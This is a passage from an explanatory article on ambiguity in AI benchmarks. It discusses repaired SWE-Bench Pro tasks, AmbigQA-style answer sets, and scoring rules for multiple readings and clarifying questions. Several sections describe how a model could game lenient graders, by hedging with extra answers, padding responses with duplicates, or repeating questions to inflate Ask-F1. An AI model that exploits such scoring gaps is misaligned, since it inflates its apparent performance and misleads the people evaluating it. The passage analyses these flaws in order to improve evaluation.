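The speed of the improvement is also easy to overstate. OpenAI says that scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, but the 23.3 percent figure appears in Deng and colleagues' paper as GPT-5's score at medium effort with a spending limit of $2 per task. In the paper's main results, without that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.6 percent.

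### Scale AI's repairs

Scale AI's most detailed answer to these criticisms is SWE-Bench Pro V2, which its researchers released with Reflection AI in October 2026. They repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

The 480 affected tasks are 66 percent of the public set, about twice the share that OpenAI called broken, but the two figures measure different things. More than half of the 480 had problems with the grading software or its setup, and many of the repairs to these tasks only stopped the benchmark from running irrelevant tests. In 141 tasks, or 19 percent of the public set, the main problem was that the tests enforced a requirement missing from the instructions.

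The engineers' rule for repairing instructions was to state any behavior that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the solution achieves it. They did not loosen tests to match the instructions. When a test depended on how the original developers happened to write their code, the engineers discarded the task, because stating the requirement would have given the solution away.

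One repaired task comes from vuls, a program that scans computers for vulnerable software. Vuls has to report the name of an installed Mac application even when the application's own record of its name is unreadable. Two agents used the name of the application's folder, as instructed, and reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. The new instructions say to remove the `.app` ending. All five systems in the comparison then passed the task, which no system had passed before.

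The engineers also confirmed some complaints that the added requirements say too much. In a task from Tutanota, an email program, the instructions had required the solver to update a particular block of code around the function `aes256Decrypt`. The new version lists only the errors the program must report. Dan and colleagues list 22 tasks whose main fault was that the instructions gave away part of the solution or the tests. The engineers also rejected 26 claims of this kind, more than for any other complaint.

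To check a repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new instructions. The team kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a good safeguard against hindsight, but it shows only that one competent reader could find the expected solution. Another might still choose a different reasonable reading and fail.

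Adding a missing requirement without giving away the solution can be difficult. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a similar effort on SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training models. The researchers added a block of requirements to faulty tasks and accepted a repair only if two models found no leaked solution and the task then passed the full audit again. Only 184 of 588 attempts succeeded.

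On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the tasks with access to GitHub blocked. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking the network does not remove what a model learned in training, and all the original fixes were public before the models they tested were released. The new instructions reduce the advantage of having seen a fix because they give every solver the requirement to remove `.app`, but a model that memorized the original patch may still be able to reproduce the rest of it.

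## AmbigQA and other datasets that keep several answers

Benchmark builders can add a requirement to a coding task so that the solver knows which reading the tests follow. They can instead leave the wording alone and accept more than one answer. For the earlier question about how many natural numbers are smaller than 5, they would accept both 4 and 5. The item's *answer set* is the list of all accepted answers, with at least one for each reasonable reading.

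Keeping several answers suits questions that people really ask, since rewriting a question slightly changes what the person wanted to know. But building an answer set requires finding every reasonable reading of the question, rather than just choosing one.

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) provides answer sets for 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. (AmbigQA is the name of the task and AmbigNQ is the dataset, but many later papers use AmbigQA for both.) The questions came from NQ-Open, an older benchmark with short answers from Wikipedia. Five people had answered each of its test questions, and two of them gave the same answer only 49.2 percent of the time on average. The true agreement is probably somewhat higher, because the answers were compared as strings, which counts different wordings of the same answer as disagreement. Min and colleagues attribute much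 of the disagreement to ambiguous questions.

### How workers built the answer sets

One question in AmbigQA is "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" According to Wikipedia, the film premiered at the Odeon Leicester Square in London on November 4, 2001, and opened in British and American cinemas on November 16. The answer set includes both dates, each with its own version of the question, one ending in "at the Odeon Leicester Square" and the other in "in cinemas".

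Min and colleagues hired crowd workers who had passed a qualification test, and used this procedure:

1. A worker received the question and a search box limited to English Wikipedia, and looked for every plausible answer.
2. If there were several, the worker edited the question once for each answer, changing as little as possible, so that only that answer would be correct.
3. Another worker did the same independently.
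4. A validator saw both lists and the pages that the two workers had opened, and could also search Wikipedia. The validator marked each list correct or incorrect, or combined the valid parts into a new list.

The validator was not needed for the 37 percent of questions where the two workers' answers matched exactly. The training questions had only one worker each and no validator.

The edited questions show which reading each answer belongs to. They can also serve as clear items, so the dataset contains a rewritten version of each ambiguous question alongside the original.

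### How often the questions had several answers

Just over half of the development questions and 56 percent of the test questions had more than one answer, and 16 percent of the test questions had four or more. Only 47 percent of the training questions had more than one, presumably because a single worker misses more answers. The measured rate of ambiguity therefore depends partly on how thoroughly people search for answers.

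How the questions were selected also matters. NQ-Open includes a question if at least one annotator found a short answer to it, but each development question had one annotator and each test question had five. If half of all annotators would find a short answer to a question, that question has a 50 percent chance of entering the development set and a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of entering the test set. The test set therefore contains more of the questions that people struggle to answer.

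Min and colleagues sorted 100 random development questions by type of ambiguity, and some fit more than one type:

| What is ambiguous | Share | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which event | 39% | In which season do Meredith and Derek marry in *Grey's Anatomy*? | Season 5 (informally), season 7 (legally) |
| Which properties count | 27% | How many episodes are in season 2 of *Seven Deadly Sins*? | 25 without a bonus video episode, 26 with it |
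| Which person or thing | 23% | How many sacks does the football player Clay Matthews have? | 69.5 (Clay Matthews Jr.), 91.5 (Clay Matthews III) |
| What type of answer | 16% | Who sings "What a Beautiful Name"? | Hillsong Live (the group), Brooke Ligertwood (the lead singer) |
| Which date | 13% | When does the new *Family Guy* season come out? | A date for each of three seasons |
| Several questions in one | 3% | Who was British prime minister and viceroy during the Quit India movement? | Winston Churchill, Victor Hope |

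The last type is not really underspecified. The question asks for two people, and a complete response names both.

### Ambiguities that appear only after research

The Harry Potter question looks clear to anyone who doesn't know about the premiere, and the Clay Matthews question looks clear to anyone who has heard of only one Clay Matthews. A benchmark builder who only rereads the questions will miss such cases, because the second reading comes from facts about the world that aren't in the wording.

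Min and colleagues tested this with a model that had to classify questions as ambiguous or not without being given any Wikipedia text. It was right 67 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for always choosing the more common label. The model's clearer versions of a question often sounded sensible but didn't fit the facts. When asked where *Snow White and the Huntsman*, a 2012 film, was filmed, it distinguished filming in 2017 from filming for the first season of a television series. These models were small by current standards, and a large model can now produce many of the relevant facts without searching.

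Workers who research a question can also find readings that few people have in mind. Someone who asks when a film "came out" usually wants to know when the public could see it, so the date of a premiere at one London cinema is a doubtful second answer. Min and colleagues asked for equally plausible answers but also told workers to find as many as possible, and these goals conflict. A small check suggests that most of the sets were still justified. Among 15 ambiguous questions for which their model had given just one of the listed answers, the researchers found four where that answer was arguably the most likely and 11 where they saw no good reason to prefer it to the others.

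A complete answer set for the *Family Guy* question would include every season, so for questions that depend on the date, workers covered at most the three most recent events before January 1, 2018. The *Family Guy* set therefore has the start dates of seasons 14, 15 and 16. This limit keeps the list short, but a model that gives the date of a later season gets no credit, even if that season is the newest at the time of the test. *CondAmbigQA* (2025), a smaller dataset that records the condition under which each answer holds, criticizes earlier datasets for not publishing the versions of Wikipedia that their annotators used. As the pages change, many stored answers become obsolete.

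### Can an answer set be complete?

AmbigQA has two agreement figures that are easy to confuse. Both compare two lists of answers using F1, which combines the precision and recall from the table of grader errors.

The first figure, 60.8, measures how closely two workers' lists of answers matched when they searched independently. The second, 89.0, compares validated answers with those of two of the paper's authors on a sample of 50 questions. These two authors were repeating the validator's job, which begins with answers that other people have proposed, so the higher figure mainly shows that people agree about which proposed answers are valid. It is weaker evidence that nobody overlooked an answer.

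We can use the first figure to estimate roughly how many answers two workers miss. Suppose a set of questions has 100 valid answers in total, and each worker finds a random 61 of them. The second worker will find about 61 percent of the first worker's answers, or 37. Their F1 is then 2 × 37 / (61 + 61), or 0.61, which matches the reported agreement. Together they find 61 + 61 − 37 = 85 answers and miss 15.

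But some answers are easier to find than others. If both workers find the obvious answers and overlook the same obscure ones, they can agree just as often and miss far more than 15. That number could also be too high, because some of their disagreements come from wrong answers or different wordings, and the validator can add an answer that both missed.

Min and colleagues found that the old NQ-Open answer was absent from AmbigQA for 29.4 percent of development questions, and they examined 50 of these. Usually the old answer was wrong, outdated or merely worded differently, but in four cases AmbigQA was missing a reasonable answer. That would be at least about 2 percent of all development questions, because the check could find a missing answer only where the old answer was missing too.

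One of the four questions asks when computers first used chips. The set contains only 1962, the year of a prototype, although Min and colleagues note that 1974, the year for production, would also be acceptable. Consider three models:

- A model that answers "1962" gets full marks.
- A model that answers "1962 for a prototype and 1974 in production" has one of its two answers marked wrong, so its precision is 50 percent.
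- A model that answers "1974" gets nothing.

The second model has the most knowledge but scores lower than the first. A single answer key also marks valid answers wrong, but here this happens only for readings that the annotators missed. The problem probably grows as models improve, because a model with knowledge beyond what two crowd workers could find in Wikipedia will give more valid answers that nobody listed.

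### Explaining the answers in a paragraph

A list of answers can leave a reader unsure why there are several. For example, a list of France's two rulers in 1830 doesn't explain that a revolution replaced one with the other. For *ASQA*, Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) therefore had trained annotators write a paragraph for each ambiguous AmbigQA question. The paragraphs average about 65 words, include all the listed answers and explain how they are related.

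AmbigQA contains 7,207 questions that at least one annotator marked as ambiguous, each with between 2 and 46 listed answers. Stelmakh and colleagues removed the 417 questions with more than six answers, because that many could not fit into a coherent paragraph. They dropped another 474, or 7 percent of the remaining 6,790, because their own annotators doubted the listed answers or the edited questions, although the annotators may have misunderstood some of these items.

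The lists also repeat some answers, so an answer set can have more entries than distinct answers. For the question of when "under God" entered the American Pledge of Allegiance, the dataset has five edited questions but only three different dates.

The same project provides another check on how reproducible the answer sets are. For 200 questions, annotators researched the questions themselves and wrote their paragraphs without seeing AmbigQA's answers. Their paragraphs contained only 51.8 percent of the listed answers, compared with 98.4 percent when annotators had the list. In a smaller comparison, human judges put the two figures at 52.7 and 94.3 percent. The annotators without the list had no special training for that task, and some may have left out answers they considered minor. They may also have found valid answers missing from the list, which are not counted in these percentages.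 Even so, a competent person answering an AmbigQA question will typically cover only part of its answer set.

### Later corrections to AmbigQA

Two projects from 2026 corrected parts of the dataset by hand. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) checked 2,000 questions for a new benchmark called QuireQA. They dropped 321 because the answers change over time. Of the 1,679 they kept, they added missing answers to 56 and corrected wrong or outdated answers to 73.

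The largest change was to the labels. The researchers decided that 206 questions labeled ambiguous were not, and that 15 labeled unambiguous were ambiguous. Their final set has 414 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, so 605 of the questions they kept must have originally been labeled ambiguous, and about a third of those lost the label.

Most of this comes from a stricter definition. Lee and colleagues treat two answers as belonging to the same reading if one response can include both without making either wrong, irrelevant or misleading. AmbigQA marks "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" as ambiguous because its answers include a peak, a state and a country. All three describe the same place, so the question has one reading under the stricter definition. That definition also merges a band with its lead singer, which removes some of the cases AmbigQA classed as ambiguous about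 answer type.

Applying the rule takes judgment, since a long enough response can include almost any two answers if it explains each one. Lee and colleagues count "When did the Simpsons first air on television?" as ambiguous because the characters appeared in short cartoons in 1987 and in their own prime-time show in 1989, but an ASQA-style paragraph would give both dates.

The bristlecone pine question should keep all three answers, because a model that names the state is right. The new label matters when a benchmark expects a response to cover every reading. Such a benchmark can reasonably mark a model down for overlooking one of the two Clay Matthewses, but not for naming the state without the country.

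Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, assembled AmbigQA-HQ, a set of 100 questions mostly from AmbigQA. They say that the original answer sets often are incomplete or contain errors, and they don't guarantee that their own are complete.

When Tang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to list all plausible answers to a question, its average F1 was 68 on the new set and 47 on 1,000 questions from the original. They counted only the listed answers that the model could give once the question was clarified, so the gap doesn't simply reflect facts it didn't know. They think errors in the original annotations probably caused the gap. The curated questions might also be easier, and scoring the same questions against the old and new answer sets would separate the two explanations.

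### Conversations with missing context

In conversation, a question can be ambiguous because of what came before it. *Abg-CoQA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example about the film *Out of Africa*. After a question about the type of character Meryl Streep played, someone asks, "What did she do?" "She" could mean the character, who tries to run a coffee plantation and has an affair, or Streep, who is an actress.

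The dataset's source, CoQA, contains conversations about short passages, and most of its questions are clear. To find more ambiguous ones, Guo and colleagues cut each conversation to the last one or two exchanges. They selected questions that a model answered correctly with the full conversation but much worse with the shortened one. Crowd workers then decided whether each question was ambiguous. If it was, they wrote a clarifying question, the possible replies to it, and an answer for each reply.

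Even after this selection, workers marked only 11.5 percent of the questions as ambiguous. In a sample of 50 ambiguous questions, about half involved an unclear reference such as "she". Most clarifying questions had two possible replies, but 11 percent had only one, usually because the worker already had a likely reading in mind and wanted to confirm it. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) reports that the ambiguous questions have 2.21 answers on average.

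The ambiguity labels are less reliable than those answer lists suggest. When two workers judged the same 68 Abg-CoQA questions, Cohen's kappa for whether a question was ambiguous was 0.26. Some of the disagreement may arise because exchanges were cut from the conversations, and one worker may guess what the missing exchanges were about while another sees two possible readings. OpenAI's developers agreed about equally poorly on whether a GitHub issue was clear.

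### Database questions with two or three valid queries

Databases provide a more controlled setting. The model receives a question and a database and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. Most such benchmarks have one reference query per question.

Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity*, created a dataset called AmbiQT by altering the databases of Spider, a popular benchmark, so that each question fits exactly two queries. They did this in four ways:

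- **Columns (1,240 questions).** They replaced one column with two that have similar names. A request for students' names, for example, can use either `full_name` or `given_name`.
- **Tables (1,417 questions).** They replaced one table with two that have similar names.
- **Joins (288 questions).** They copied a column into an extra table, so a query can read everything from one table or combine two.
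- **Stored totals (101 questions).** They added a table of precomputed figures, so a query can calculate the average weight of each type of pet or look it up.

Changing the database let the researchers closely control the alternatives, but it also produced odd databases. In *AMBROSIA*, Saparina and Lapata (2024) object that copying and renaming a table duplicates its information, which good database design avoids. The duplication can also make the ambiguity harmless, as in the sorting task with a single customer. If two tables contain the same rows, both queries return the same result, and a grader that runs them will accept both without an answer set.

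Saparina and Lapata designed their own dataset, Ambrosia, to avoid this. They had a language model generate databases in which a question could keep several meanings, and people wrote the questions. The researchers then ran the queries for each reading and checked that the results differed. The dataset covers three kinds of ambiguity:

- **Scope (501 questions).** "What activities does each gym offer?" may ask for a separate list for each gym or for the activities that all gyms share. If one gym offers yoga and boxing and another offers yoga and swimming, the second reading returns only yoga.
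- **Attachment (362 questions).** In "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers.
- **Vagueness (414 questions).** A question about who issued a certificate of deposit may refer to the bank, the branch or both.

### Natural and constructed ambiguity

The five datasets differ in how much of their ambiguity the researchers created:

| Dataset | Where the ambiguity comes from | Ambiguous questions | Answers per ambiguous question |
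|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Real Google searches | 7,207 of 14,042 | 2 to 46 listed |
| ASQA | AmbigQA | 6,316 | 2 to 6 listed |
| Abg-CoQA | Conversations with earlier turns removed | 994 of 8,615 | Usually 2, at most 4 |
| AmbiQT | Altered databases | About 3,000 | 2 |
| Ambrosia | Questions and databases made to be ambiguous | 1,277 | 2 or 3 |

Researchers who create an ambiguity know which readings they intended, so their answer sets are easier to complete. They can also check that each reading leads to a different result, as in Ambrosia. When questions come from real searches, nobody can know whether another annotator would have found one more answer.

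But only natural questions can show how often ambiguity occurs and which forms it takes. In a constructed dataset, the makers decide what share of the questions is ambiguous. Even Abg-CoQA's 11.5 percent reflects the cuts and the selection. When Guo and colleagues tried the same selection on another set of conversations, only 2 percent of 50 pilot questions were ambiguous.

Constructed items also tend to follow a few patterns. *ARCS* (2026) points out that each question in AmbiQT and Ambrosia has only one ambiguous point, while a real request may have several. Three independent points with two readings each produce 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings, and listing them all quickly becomes impractical as the number of points grows.

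A model can learn such patterns without getting much better at recognizing ambiguity. In *Disambiguate First Parse Later* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025), a model trained on AmbiQT-style examples found both queries for 63.2 percent of AmbiQT's questions, but found all the valid queries for only 0.4 percent of Ambrosia's questions. Some of the drop comes from Ambrosia's different databases and more complex queries, but the model still found at least one valid query for 38 percent of Ambrosia's questions.

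A constructed question can be so vague that no answer set could cover it. Lee and colleagues made additional test questions by having GPT-4o remove details from clear trivia questions, which turned "In which year was CNN founded?" into "When was it founded?" A list of valid answers to the new question would need the founding date of every organization in the world, so the only sensible response is to ask what "it" refers to.

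## Scoring rules that credit more than one reading

A benchmark with answer sets also needs a rule for how many of the accepted answers a response must give and how to score a response that adds wrong ones. Depending on the rule, the same response can score anything from 0 to 1.

### One question under seven rules

AmbigQA includes a question about the number of episodes in season 2 of *Seven Deadly Sins*, a Japanese animated series. The accepted answers are 25, which excludes the bonus episode, and 26, which includes it. Three possible responses are "25", "25 or 26", and "24, 25, 26 or 27".

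In the formulas below, *n* is the number of answers in the answer set (here 2), *m* is the number of answers in the response, and *k* is the number of accepted answers the response includes. The single key is 25. For the weighted rule, suppose 70 percent of the people who ask this question want the count without the bonus episode.

| Rule | Score | "25" | "25 or 26" | "24, 25, 26 or 27" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
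| Single key, exact match | 1 if the response equals the key, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any-reading credit, lenient | 1 if k ≥ 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Likelihood-weighted credit | Sum of the probabilities of the readings answered correctly | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Coverage | k / n | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | k / m | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Set F1 | 2k / (m + n) | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Full coverage | 1 if k = n, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

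A model does best under the single-key rule by guessing which reading the key's author intended. A response of "26" would score 0.

*Any-reading credit* rewards a correct answer to any reasonable reading of the question. The lenient form in the table accepts a response if at least one answer in it is correct. A stricter form also requires the response to commit to one answer, so "25" and "26" would each pass and both lists would fail.

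Either form can reward a model for answering the wrong question. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 1,832 AmbigQA questions. The researchers picked one reading of each question at random as the one the user meant. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right answer for that reading 59.1 percent of the time, and for any listed reading 75.6 percent. When the researchers replaced each ambiguous question with the clear version for the chosen reading, the two scores became 68.7 and 74.2 percent. The remaining gap of 5.5 points comes from responses that any-reading credit marks correct even though they answered a different reading from the one now spelled out in the question.

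*Likelihood-weighted credit* is the chance that a response contains the answer a randomly chosen asker wants. A model that can give only one answer scores best by choosing the most common reading, which is a useful skill. Two other rules are special cases: the single-key rule puts all the weight on one reading (though it treats lists differently), and coverage weights every reading equally.

The probability of each reading is hard to find. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes these probabilities in its definitions but treats all readings as equally likely in practice. AmbigQA's workers found its readings by searching Wikipedia, and Baan and colleagues point out that nobody can now reconstruct what the original searchers meant. A benchmark builder who wanted realistic probabilities would have to ask a sample of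 people what they would mean by each question.

*Coverage* rewards complete responses, and *full coverage* gives no credit for an incomplete one. Full coverage is much harder to achieve. Saparina and Lapata's system in *Disambiguate First Parse Later* found at least one valid query for 84.4 percent of the ambiguous database questions in Ambrosia, which is enough for lenient any-reading credit. It found every valid query, as full coverage requires, for only 18.8 percent.

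### Hedging

Four of the seven rules give full marks to "24, 25, 26 or 27", which tells someone asking about the series very little. This is an example of *hedging*, which means adding answers to improve the odds that one of them counts. "25 or 26" also gives more than one number, but it reflects a real ambiguity, so a good rule should treat the two lists differently.

Suppose a model is sure that 25 is acceptable but doesn't know whether the answer set also contains 26. Its best choice depends on the rule:

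| Rule | Adding 26 if the set contains it | Adding 26 if the set doesn't contain it | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Score rises from 0.5 to 1 | Score stays at 1 | Always add it |
| Precision | Score stays at 1 | Score falls from 1 to 0.5 | Never add it |
| Set F1 | Score rises from 0.67 to 1 | Score falls from 1 to 0.67 | Add it if it is more likely than not to be accepted |

Set F1 therefore gives a sensible incentive, but a single number doesn't show why a response scored low. "25" and "24, 25, 26 or 27" both get 0.67, although the first is correct but incomplete and the second makes the reader guess among four numbers. Reporting precision and coverage alongside F1 separates the two cases.

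A model can also pad a response by repeating an answer. Min and colleagues' formula for AmbigQA checks each answer in the response separately against the answer set. If the set lists "25" and "twenty-five" as spellings of the same answer, the formula, read literally, would count a response containing both as two correct answers and give it a set F1 of 1, even though the response omits 26. A grader can prevent this by pairing each accepted answer with at most one answer from the response.

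### Checking the stated reading

The answer "25 or 26" gets a perfect set F1, but the person who asked still doesn't know which number to use. "25 without the bonus episode, 26 with it" tells them. Stating the reading behind each number also makes hedging harder, because a model that adds 24 and 27 has to invent a reading for each.

The full AmbigQA task asks for this information in the form of rewritten questions. A response consists of pairs, each with a rewritten question xᵢ and an answer yᵢ. The grader gives every pair a score between 0 and 1:

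cᵢ = the largest value, over all listed answers j, of [yᵢ matches answer j] × f(xᵢ, x̄ⱼ)

The bracket equals 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. The function f measures how similar the response's rewritten question is to x̄ⱼ, the annotators' version for that answer. Precision is the sum of the cᵢ divided by m, recall is the same sum divided by n, and F1 is their harmonic mean. If f always equals 1, the result is the ordinary set F1.

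Min and colleagues use two versions of f. One is BLEU, a standard measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. BLEU can give too much credit, because even a poor rewrite repeats most of the original question. They therefore devised EDIT-F1, which compares only the words that each rewrite adds to or removes from the original. In their example, the annotators changed "made" to "wrote" in the question "Who made the play the crucible?" A response that adds "in 2012" instead gets an EDIT-F1 of 0, since the two sets of changes have nothing in common.

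EDIT-F1 can still give a wrong reading the same score as a right one. Suppose the annotators added "without the bonus episode" for 25 and "with the bonus episode" for 26. A response that writes "extra" instead of "bonus" matches three of the four added words each time and scores 0.75. A response that swaps the readings, giving 25 as the count with the bonus episode, also matches three of four words and scores 0.75. A person or a language model would better judge whether a stated reading fits its answer.

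### One reward for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones

In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), Saparina and Lapata trained a model to respond with up to five pairs, each consisting of a stated reading and its answer. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several responses to a question and the training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scoring rule therefore directly shapes how the model behaves. It works in three steps:

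1. The program compares every answer in the response with every listed answer. For database queries, the similarity is 1 if both queries return the same results and 0 otherwise. For ordinary questions, it is the word-overlap F1 between the two answers.
2. The program pairs response answers with listed answers, using each at most once, so that the total similarity T is as high as possible.
3. If the question has several listed answers, the reward is coverage, T / n. If it has only one, the reward is precision, T / m.

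One of their examples concerns a passage about Silesia. After a question about Bohemia's rule, someone asks, "What other state ruled it?" Suppose the listed answers are "Greater Moravia", "the early Polish state" and "the Holy Roman Empire", and a response gives "Greater Moravia", "Moravia" and "the Holy Roman Empire". "Moravia" has a similarity of 0.67 to the listed answer "Greater Moravia", but that answer is already paired with its exact match. The similarities of the paired answers therefore add up to 2, and the coverage is 2/3. Without one-to-one pairing, the repeated answer would raise the coverage to 0.89.

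The reward for ambiguous questions doesn't penalize hedging, so "24, 25, 26 or 27" would earn the full reward on the *Seven Deadly Sins* question. The reward for clear questions does penalize it, and the same response would earn 0.25 if 25 were the only listed answer. The model isn't told whether a question is ambiguous, so it can do well on both kinds only by learning to recognize ambiguity.

The model needs both rewards to learn how many answers a question calls for. If only coverage were rewarded, it could fill all five places every time without losing reward. It would do best by giving its single safest answer to every question if only precision were rewarded.

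An experiment with the training data came close to the second case. Clear questions greatly outnumber ambiguous ones in both training sets, so Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous ones until there were three for every clear one. Without this repetition, the precision reward applied to most of the training. Full coverage fell from 61.0 to 15.5 percent on Abg-CoQA, the dataset of conversations about short passages, and from 74.1 to 9.2 percent on Ambrosia. Precision on ambiguous questions rose above 80 percent on both datasets.

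### Results against prompting and fine-tuning

The trained model was a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Saparina and Lapata compared it with models that received only instructions to look for several readings, and with the same small model after ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce the listed answers. The training sets contained 741 ambiguous and 5,727 clear questions for Abg-CoQA, and 1,026 ambiguous and 2,380 clear questions for Ambrosia. All figures are percentages:

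| Dataset and method | Coverage, ambiguous | Precision, ambiguous | Full coverage, ambiguous | Coverage, clear | Precision, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abg-CoQA** | | | | | |
| Small model, prompted | 62.3 | 42.7 | 45.5 | 77.7 | 40.6 |
| Best prompted model with 235 billion parameters | 66.2 | 49.7 | 50.4 | 82.1 | 47.2 |
| Small model, fine-tuned | 48.1 | 70.3 | 20.3 | 77.6 | 70.6 |
| Small model, two rewards | 78.1 | 53.5 | 61.0 | 90.9 | 40.7 |
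| **Ambrosia** | | | | | |
| Small model, prompted | 22.5 | 30.8 | 3.8 | 22.0 | 18.8 |
| Best prompted model with 235 billion parameters | 46.2 | 48.9 | 18.3 | 74.1 | 57.8 |
| Small model, fine-tuned | 68.5 | 75.6 | 58.8 | 77.7 | 74.7 |
| Small model, two rewards | 82.4 | 77.5 | 74.1 | 88.7 | 74.7 |

On Ambrosia, the model trained with two rewards was at least as good as the others in every column. On Abg-CoQA, it found more of the accepted answers but also gave many unwanted ones. Its precision of 40.7 percent on clear questions suggests it typically gave more than two answers where one was enough. Saparina and Lapata argue that when safety is at stake, giving too many plausible readings is better than silently choosing a wrong one.

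A different scoring rule would change the winner on Abg-CoQA. When the averages in the table are combined, the model with two rewards has an approximate F1 of 0.64 on ambiguous questions and 0.56 on clear ones, while the fine-tuned model has 0.57 and 0.74. The test set has 932 clear questions and only 123 ambiguous ones, so the fine-tuned model would be well ahead overall.

On Ambrosia's questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached full coverage of at most 16.0 and 14.5 percent, respectively. That comparison favors the small model, because it had trained on Ambrosia and could learn which kinds of ambiguity the dataset contains. AmbiQT, the dataset of altered databases, is a fairer test because none of the models had trained on it. The model with two rewards found every valid query for 49.1 percent of AmbiQT's questions, compared with 38.2 percent for the best prompted model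 and 9.1 percent for the fine-tuned model.

The untrained small model answered each ambiguous Ambrosia question ten separate times, with a prompt that didn't mention ambiguity. The ten responses never included all the valid queries for any question, because the model kept producing queries for the same reading.

Requiring the model to state its readings barely changed its coverage on either dataset, compared with a version trained the same way that gave only answers. It raised precision on ambiguous Abg-CoQA questions from 45.5 to 53.5 percent, but did not raise it on Ambrosia. Three annotators judged each pair of reading and answer from 30 ambiguous questions in each dataset, and found that the reading fit the answer about 90 percent of the time. They checked only whether the two agreed, so a pair could pass with an incorrect answer.

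### When a clarifying question should count

A model could also respond to the *Seven Deadly Sins* question by asking, "Do you want to count the bonus episode?" All seven rules score this as 0, since it contains no answer. Giving automatic credit for asking would be worse, because a model could earn full marks by asking about everything without knowing any of the answers. A better rule is to reply to the model's question and then score the answer it gives.

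Benchmarks usually have a language model play the person who replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, create one simulated user for each accepted answer:

1. The model asks its question.
2. Each user replies in a way that fits the answer they want. The user who wants 25 says no to the bonus episode, and the user who wants 26 says yes.
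3. The model answers each user separately.
4. The grader compares each answer with the one that user wanted, and calculates an F1 score across all users.

Step 4 is stricter than set F1. If the model told the first user 26 and the second user 25, it would have produced both accepted answers, but it would score 0 because each user got the wrong one.

The procedure also deals with unhelpful questions. If a model asks which country the user lives in, neither user can give a reply that points to 25 or 26. The simulated user declines to reply, and the grader counts the answer as wrong. The same happens if a reply contains the wanted answer, since the model could copy it.

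The simulated user in this setup can still reveal too much about the answer. With Llama 3 as the underlying model, Zhang and colleagues raised F1 on ambiguous questions from 19.2 for direct answers to 31.7 for their best version that always asks a clarifying question. On questions with only one accepted answer, F1 rose by almost as much, from 31.2 to 42.9. Those questions need no disambiguation, so the users' replies were probably providing hints. The simulated user knows the wanted answer and can hint at it without stating it, for example by replying "the 1980s" when a company began in 1987.

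A safer design tells the user only which reading they have in mind. Berant and colleagues pick one reading at random, give the user a clear version of the question, and tell the user to rely only on what the model says. If the model lists several answers, the user must choose the one that fits the reading. The user can do this easily if the model answers "25 without the bonus episode, 26 with it", but can only guess if it answers "25 or 26".

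A model can also lose points for the simulated user's mistakes. When Saparina and Lapata had their system ask an open-ended question instead of listing readings, full coverage fell from 61.0 to 55.3 percent on Abg-CoQA and from 74.1 to 63.4 percent on Ambrosia. Some questions targeted the wrong point, but in other cases the simulated users left out plausible replies. The researchers had not trained the model to ask questions, so the results don't show that listing is better in general.

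### Penalizing needless questions

If questions are free, a model should ask one whenever there is any chance that it will help. Zhang and colleagues discourage this during training by preferring the direct answer when asking and answering satisfy the same number of users. Berant and colleagues put a price on each question and each word:

reward = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the final answer)

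Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The penalties α and β depend on the situation. A driver listening to a spoken response would probably want a high β, and someone who dislikes long exchanges would want a high α.

Suppose a question costs 15 points. The table gives the average reward for three ways of handling the *Seven Deadly Sins* question:

| Strategy | Readings equally likely, β = 1 | Readings equally likely, β = 3 | 90% want 25, β = 3 |
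|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "25" | 49 | 47 | 87 |
| Ask, then give one number | 84 | 82 | 82 |
| "25 without the bonus episode, 26 with it" | 92 | 76 | 76 |

The best strategy changes from listing to asking when the penalty per word rises, and from asking to guessing when one reading becomes much more likely. In general, a model should ask a question if it raises expected accuracy by more than α, the penalty for asking it. The models that Berant and colleagues tested didn't make these adjustments when the prompt only stated the penalties, but a model trained on this reward did.

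Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, score the questions themselves. Their coding and database tasks each have three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two instructions that conflict. A simulated colleague fills a gap only if the agent asks about it. Their score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of two shares:

- Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap.
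- Recall is the share of the gaps that the agent's questions resolve.

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80 percent recall, 8 percent precision, and an Ask-F1 of 14.5 percent.

The formula fails to penalize two kinds of needless questions. An agent could repeat a relevant question ten times without losing precision, because every repetition concerns a real gap. Every task also has gaps, so the benchmark can't measure whether an agent asks needless questions about tasks that are already clear.

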